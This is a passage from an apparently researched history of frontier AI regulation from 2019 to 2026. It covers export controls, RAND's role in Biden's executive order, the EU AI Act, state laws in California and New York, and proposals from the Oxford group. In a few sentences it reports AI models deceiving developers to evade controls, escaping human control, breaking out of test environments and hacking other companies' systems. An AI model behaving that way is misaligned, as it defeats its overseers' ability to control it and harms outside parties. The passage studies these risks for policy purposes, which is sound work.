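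Others in Washington reached the same conclusion about equipment. By January 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government, had recommended controls on it, preferably together with Japan and the Netherlands (Abdelhady, 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). Matheny was a member of the commission, so its recommendation was not independent of CSET's. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, as a third supporter.

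### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some chip-making equipment. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* quotes the official reasons, which included military planning, the design of nuclear weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

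The equipment controls followed CSET's advice, but the chip controls fitted it less well. Flynn had wanted equipment controls to come first, but the government imposed both together. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* had also recommended keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips, so that democracies could influence how China used them. Refusing to sell those chips gives up some of that influence. CSET's position was not fixed, however, and a paper by one of its researchers, listed on its *Saif Khan* page, proposed controls on both equipment and advanced chips, in cooperation with allies.

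Khan's career is the best evidence that CSET's work reached policymakers. He moved from CSET to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, to work on semiconductors and AI. He later became the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI, according to IFP, the think tank where he is now a fellow. He also had a link to Oxford, having co-written *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a GovAI report on the US government's powers over AI. Matheny, Toner, Flynn and Ding commented on the report, which came out in the month Matheny joined the White House.

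But CSET's former staff were only some of the officials involved. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. According to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, Krueger had coordinated policy on AI and semiconductor exports at the National Security Council since 2020, before Biden took office. Matheny had left the White House four months before the controls appeared.

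The controls also differed in purpose from the frontier agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as an attempt to preserve a large American lead in general-purpose technology, especially advanced computing. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, told an interviewer that the United States was at last "pushing back in the tech war" with China. An American company could still train any model it liked. The controls addressed who would lead in AI but did not address whether the leader's models would be safe. They did help the case for compute governance by showing that a government could use chips to slow a rival's AI development.

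### Ben Buchanan's secondment

Ben Buchanan was another official who had come from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which is based on government records, reports that Matheny brought Buchanan, then director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, into the White House to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

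Semafor had called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the chip restrictions. It presented his secondment as a possible conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in Anthropic, which later supported the export controls.

Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had reported only to Biden and his senior staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

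According to the records, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, but the federal government repaid the university every month, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for that work. It had paid for much of the centre that made him a candidate for the job, which is a less direct kind of influence. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

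The article also reports that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", without naming the rule. This was most likely the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025, to limit AI chip sales worldwide. The Department of Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. The October 2022 controls were a separate, earlier measure.

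### Horizon fellows and RAND

Zwetsloot later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By October 2023, current and former fellows were working on AI in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, in two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

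Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system with Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on that proposal, but said the senator made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

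Zwetsloot told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their views on long-term risks, or choose which offices they joined. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, although it also said it valued a range of views. Horizon gave the network access to Congress. Its placements do not show what the fellows changed there, and a senator who asks for an AI specialist may already have decided to legislate.

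RAND became a centre of this work after Matheny arrived. *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), an interview published on RAND's website that August, lists preventing technological disaster as one of his three priorities. Jeff Alstott, who joined him at RAND, had a similar background. He had managed research on AI and biosecurity at IARPA and then worked on technology in Biden's White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI. It later added $10.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy, he divided that among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for studying China and a research fund.

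Heim, GovAI's main specialist on compute, also moved to RAND around the start of 2024. That was probably too late for him to influence Biden's executive order as a RAND employee, though his colleagues could have read his papers long before.

### RAND's part in the executive order

RAND's staff were advising Congress on licensing well before the July paper. On 19 April 2023, the day Matheny called for licensing in the Senate, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott described it as his own work, not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said he asked this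 because the proposal was not yet final.

The email shows that Alstott, a researcher in Washington, had drafted a licensing plan four weeks before Altman testified and eleven weeks before Anderljung and colleagues published theirs. Alstott may have seen early drafts from the Oxford group, but his proposal makes it less likely that the July paper gave Congress the idea.

RAND then helped with Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. How much it helped is disputed. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had assisted the White House. That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator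 Ted Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

The two accounts are compatible, since written recommendations can serve as a first draft, but neither shows how much of RAND's wording survived. RAND has since described its influence less modestly. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), published by RAND, Sella Nevo called its AI centre "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy". Nevo was promoting the centre, while the spokesperson in 2023 was answering criticism of it.

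### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, claimed in his September 2024 letter that the order captured "all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee a year earlier. He saw the order as part of a plan to censor speech and protect large AI companies, and demanded that RAND explain its role.

Alstott gave that testimony on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The table compares the six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) with the matching provisions of the order (Federal Register 2023).

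| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips), secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations a second, and told the Department of Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers | Security standards for clusters; checks on American customers |
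| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps from 10^26 operations upwards | Required developers to report how they protected models above 10^26 operations | A duty to protect them to any particular standard |
| Have independent experts assess frontier models before, during and after training, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report the results of their own safety tests | Independent assessment; a way to hold back a model |
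| Create a safe harbour in which companies and officials can share safety problems | Nothing in the sections on safety and innovation | The whole recommendation |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, check their customers | Told the White House science office to write a screening framework that included customer checks, and made federal research funding depend on buying from suppliers that followed it | A general legal duty on sellers |
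| Make sellers screen DNA orders over a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Included dangerous sequences in the same framework | A minimum length; a general legal duty on sellers |

Cruz's claim is therefore too strong. The order covered the subjects of five recommendations, but it usually replaced a duty to do something with a duty to report it, or with a condition on federal money. It came closest to Alstott on the reporting of computing clusters, but even there its threshold of 10^20 floating-point operations a second was much higher. To reach it, an owner would have needed about 320,000 A100 chips or about 100,000 of the faster H100s, compared with the 10,000 chips Alstott suggested.

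The largest difference concerns independent assessment. Alstott compared it with the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and wanted developers to delay models that failed. This was the recommendation closest to a licence. Whatever RAND drafted, the White House did not adopt it, or the approval system that Matheny and Alstott had both proposed in April. One reason may be that a president can only use powers that Congress has already granted. The order left the question open by telling the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

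Even a closer match would not have shown that officials copied the testimony, because RAND may already have sent the White House its drafts by September. In that case, Alstott's testimony repeated what he had already recommended in private.

Matheny's written statement of April 2023 is better evidence of RAND's influence. In it he proposed reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, and six months later the order used the same law to require reports on computing clusters and models. Few people would have thought of using a law about industrial supplies for national defence to monitor AI models, so this match is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared concern about biological weapons.

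### Which ideas came from where

Several provisions that RAND supported drew on policies older than its work on AI. The rules on cloud customers extended a January 2021 order, issued in the last days of Trump's first term, on foreign hackers who rented American servers. The DNA framework built on existing government guidance. The provisions came from Washington's security institutions, and the Oxford group had at most a small part in them. The proposals by Brundage and colleagues and by Heim and Egan for checks on cloud customers may have helped officials see a new use for the 2021 order.

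The origin of the 10^26 figure is less certain. Anderljung and colleagues used it in July 2023, Alstott in September and Biden in October, so it could plausibly have passed from the July paper to the White House through RAND. But Matheny had proposed a threshold of 10^27 bit operations in April, which equals about 6 × 10^25 FLOP if each 16-bit calculation counts as 16 bit operations. RAND was therefore already close to the final number before the July paper came out. Alstott explained his figure as several times larger than any system yet made, so he need not have taken it from the paper.

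The strongest sign of the July paper's influence is in the order's definition of the models it covered. Biden's officials gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The July paper had given similar examples, and its phrase about escaping human control is almost identical. Two groups are unlikely to arrive independently at such an unusual phrase, though they might easily choose the same dangers.

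The shared wording does not show who brought it to the White House. RAND's drafters or any official who had read the paper could have copied it. It could also have come through the AI companies whose staff helped write the paper.

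## Which proposals became law, 2023 to 2026

The executive order, which described escaping human control in the same phrase as the July paper, was in force for less than fifteen months. Other governments put parts of the 2023 agenda into statutes, which are harder to undo. None of those statutes requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

### Promises and an executive order

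The earliest measures were voluntary. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises to the White House about future models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test these models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased models against theft, and publish reports on what each model could and could not do. No agency was responsible for checking that they kept these promises, and the document set no penalty for breaking them. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts the promises among the existing "building blocks" of an American safety regime, even though nobody can enforce them.

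Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, turned some of the promises into duties. It covered companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These companies had to report to the Department of Commerce on their training runs, who held the model's parameters, how they protected the parameters from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The order itself set no fines, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, under which wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

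The order mainly gave the government information, one of the three building blocks that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. It also asked officials to write guidance on testing, but a company could report an alarming result and still release the model.

The order was also easier to undo than a statute, because a president could revoke it without a vote of Congress. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

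### Europe's supervisory authority

The July paper drew mostly on American law, and its authors thought their discussion applied most directly to the United States. But the European Union came closest to the supervisory authority they described. It was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in 2023 it "scrambled" to add rules for generative models.

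The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

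A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details of the Act. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework that sets out how they will measure risks and when they will act on them. They also agree to send the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The code calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. Signing is optional. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

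Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This resembles the middle level of enforcement in the July paper, with fines and exclusion from the market but no licence, so a developer must submit its report but does not have to wait for an answer.

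### California's veto and its second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, the most demanding American bill of the period. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by retraining an existing one, if the extra training was large enough.

The bill would have required a developer to have a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training began. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have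 protected whistleblowers. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation.

Even SB 1047 would not have required developers to obtain a licence. A developer would have judged for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, though a court might later have disagreed.

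Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, which amounts to a preference for rules on uses. He also objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection is harder to take at face value, because exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26. He seems to have objected more to the requirements SB 1047 set for large models than to how it identified them.

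SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two levels. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information when it releases the model, and has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also do the following:

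- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers

The law forbids retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

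The new law dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. A developer must follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for it, so a vague framework is easier to obey than a strict one. The penalties are also small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with 3 per cent under the European Act.

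### New York and Illinois

New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way within a single year. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law.

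The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

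Illinois followed in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three state laws because all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Proposals against instruments

The table compares the July paper's main proposals with the two federal measures, the European Act and the bills in California and New York. "RAISE" means the law as amended.

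| Proposal | White House promises (2023) | Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | EU AI Act and code (2024–25) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Promises only | Guidance only | Yes | Yes | Company writes its own | Company writes its own |
| Reporting to government | Promised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing or audit | Promised | No | In the code, with exceptions | Annual audit | Disclosure only | Disclosure only |
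| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisory enforcement | No | Commerce, for reports only | Commission: fines and withdrawal | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; new state office |
| Licence to train or release | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Reporting requirements were adopted most widely, followed by requirements to publish safety frameworks. Both were easy for companies to accept, since several had begun to publish frameworks before any law required it. Requirements for outside testing were less successful. SB 1047 would have required audits, but it was vetoed, and the two later laws only require developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved.

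The July paper had left licences for later, so the empty last row does not mean that governments rejected it. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that rules made too early might become fixed while knowledge was still poor. Legislators took some account of that danger. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new Act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. The American laws depart from the paper more clearly on standards. Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts, companies and the public to write these together, but in California and New York each large developer writes its own.

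### Attempts to override the states

With Biden's order gone, state laws were the main binding rules for frontier developers in the United States, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, Republicans again sought support for similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not itself cancel any of them.

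Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, proposed a compromise in which Congress would override state laws but regulate frontier developers itself. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he won over Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

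The draft copied much of the state laws but would have narrowed them in places. California's law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is one of the dangers the July paper had singled out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a safety incident left out such deception, though for other incidents it dropped the requirement that someone had been harmed.

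Obernolte introduced a slimmer bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among its sponsors. It applied to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and added duties for "large" developers. According to a commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a large developer had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a developer would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered a similar mix of compute and spending thresholds in 2025, though their sample law set the spending threshold at $1 billion in a single year.

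The bill would still have overridden state laws, but only on three subjects. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported it, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that uniform rules were better than fifty different ones. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

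### Voluntary reviews and promised audits

The Trump administration also returned to voluntary agreements. Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models in the days before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, the journalist Allison Mollenkamp reported. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House.

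In early December the six agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord provides for outside scrutiny, whereas the state laws had mostly relied on disclosure, but it again includes no penalty.

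It is less clear how voluntary the reviews are. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". ARI had also said that officials regularly blocked releases without specifying their criteria. If these accounts are right, the United States had something close to licensing in practice by late 2026, but no statute setting out what a developer must prove or how it could appeal.

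### Three proposals before Congress in December 2026

Congress was discussing three serious frontier AI bills at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills.

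| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Trahan published a summary on 19 November | Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
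| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a model |

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the licences people debated in 2023. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill licenses models when they are released. This matches the deployment licence in the July paper and most of what Altman and Matheny had asked senators for in spring 2023.

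The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, even if they are slow or unsure, whereas under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts a dangerous model is stopped only if officials step in. That makes the regulator's speed and competence much more important under the MONITOR Act, especially if new models arrive every few months.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the MONITOR Act on models that a company uses only internally, which a licence to release does not cover, because government evaluators would test models before internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capability, or how fast the developer increased the resources that went into them. The July paper included a similar proposal to cap each training run at a multiple of the last one known to be safe. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that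 their models take against other people.

Supporters of these bills can now point to events that were hypothetical in 2023. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Such incidents are evidence that voluntary precautions have failed, which is one of the July paper's two conditions for licensing. Whether they also meet the other, a sufficient chance of large-scale harm, is a matter of judgement.

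Any of the three bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse. Schiff would then have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act a month after he first introduced it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, since Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

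## Oxford proposals that governments left out

The frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 rely on measures that people were already debating in 2023. The Oxford researchers and their collaborators also suggested that AI companies should share extreme profits, that private regulators should compete for companies' business, and that countries should lose trade if they supervise AI badly. Bostrom considered constant surveillance of everyone. Governments took up none of these ideas in 2023, though a milder version of private regulation entered American state law in 2026.

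### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. Companies would promise before earning such profits, since a company that already had them would have little reason to give them away. A company would give up little by promising early, because its chance of earning such profits would still be small. The paper proposed using the money to benefit people everywhere, for instance by paying for retraining or community work if AI destroyed jobs. All six authors listed GovAI at Oxford as their affiliation.

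The clause works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues measured the slices against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that ordinary growth would not trigger large payments. Their example was a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Slice in the example | Payment |
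|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | First $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | Next $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | Remaining $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated the promise's cost in 2019 to a company with a 1 per cent chance of reaching this position, after which it would pay the same sum every year. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, they got $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At exactly 10 per cent the estimate should be nearer $1 billion, but the promise still looks affordable for a large company.

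The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interests and courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

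O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing the profits instead might be better overall, but they saw two advantages in the clause. Its supporters would need to persuade only individual companies, not a political majority, and the money could cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. They also worried that companies would avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, or would simply refuse, which would be hard to challenge in court if the company earned nearly 2 per cent of world output.

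*Democratising AI* (2023) still presented the voluntary clause as a middle way of sharing AI profits. But neither Biden's executive order nor the frontier AI laws that followed it in Europe, California and New York include provisions for companies to share their profits.

### Private regulators that compete

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, started from the shortage of money and technical skill in government. Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the National Science Foundation, which supplied most American public funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion in all fields. Clark and Hadfield wanted to draw private money and engineers into regulation itself. For self-driving cars, their scheme might work like this:

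1. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods would meet the target.
3. Every car company must hire one of them, but can switch to another.
4. The private regulator chooses its methods. It might collect data from the cars and use AI to spot dangerous driving.
5. The government tracks accidents under each regulator, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that misses the target.

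The government decides how safe the cars must be and licenses the regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. The licences that Altman and Matheny discussed in 2023 were for AI developers or their models, not for regulators.

Neither author listed an Oxford affiliation. Clark worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield was at the University of Toronto and also held posts at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Both wrote with members of the Oxford group on other projects, Clark on the 2018 report on misuse and Hadfield later on the July 2023 paper. The proposal therefore came more from the group's wider network than from Oxford itself.

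Clark and Hadfield saw that a private regulator might win customers by being lenient, and cited the role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. They also thought competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI, which is a serious problem for frontier AI because it has few developers. Targets would also be hard to set, because a government can count car accidents but cannot measure how many AI-assisted pandemics each private regulator has prevented.

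*Regulatory Markets* (2023) set out the idea again in April, shortly before Altman's Senate testimony, but it had no visible effect on that year's measures. Two years later, a similar model appeared in a California bill, SB 813. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies could have volunteered for certification by an independent verification organisation in exchange for some protection from liability. The bill stalled that year. A revised version passed the legislature on 30 August 2026, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported, and Newsom signed it in September. He also signed a law creating a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

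*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, describes a model very close to Clark and Hadfield's. Government sets the outcomes, and licensed expert organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. The major difference is that companies opt in to Fathom's model, whereas Clark and Hadfield would not have let any company go unregulated. The resemblance does not prove that Fathom took the design from them.

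Virginia and Connecticut have moved more cautiously. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of the model, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot. Illinois made audits compulsory for AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist. California, by contrast, is building a supply of qualified auditors before it requires anyone to use this kind of verification.

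### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed a system for AI similar to the one used in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The United States can then ban airlines from a country that falls short, so a country with a poor regulator can lose business. Four of the paper's 12 authors listed Oxford or GovAI as an affiliation, and two worked at Microsoft.

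A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified.

If a country lost its certificate for letting developers release dangerous models untested, its companies could no longer sell products containing AI to member countries. A member that kept trading with it would risk losing its own certificate. International agreements often fail because each state would rather leave enforcement to the others. Under this scheme, a state that wanted to avoid enforcement would need many others to stop enforcing at the same time.

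National regulators would deal with the companies, which makes the plan less intrusive than one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues thought this would reassure states with leading developers, which might fear that foreign inspectors would steal technical secrets. They left out military AI because they expected progress on it to be slower. They also recommended exploring a register of AI chip owners, which Shavit's inspection scheme would need too.

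Trager, Kreps and Harack pointed out in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the organisation without waiting for everyone. The full report recommended that a global summit set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit took place less than three months later and produced a declaration but did not create an organisation.

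The plan also depended on domestic law in the leading AI countries. Trager and colleagues thought those countries would probably soon combine licensing, or something close to it, with liability for harm. The United States, which had more leading developers than any other country, passed no such law, so an international body would have had little to certify there.

Governments did use trade as a tool, but for a different purpose. American chip controls restrict sales to China regardless of how well China supervises its developers, so they give it no incentive to improve that supervision. Certification was meant to provide that incentive. Researchers still discuss the idea, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the plan in arguing for a conditional safety treaty.

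### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a ban would not stop everyone who wanted to set one off.

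Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three conditions changes. First, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. Second, states have no reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems among themselves. Third, people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

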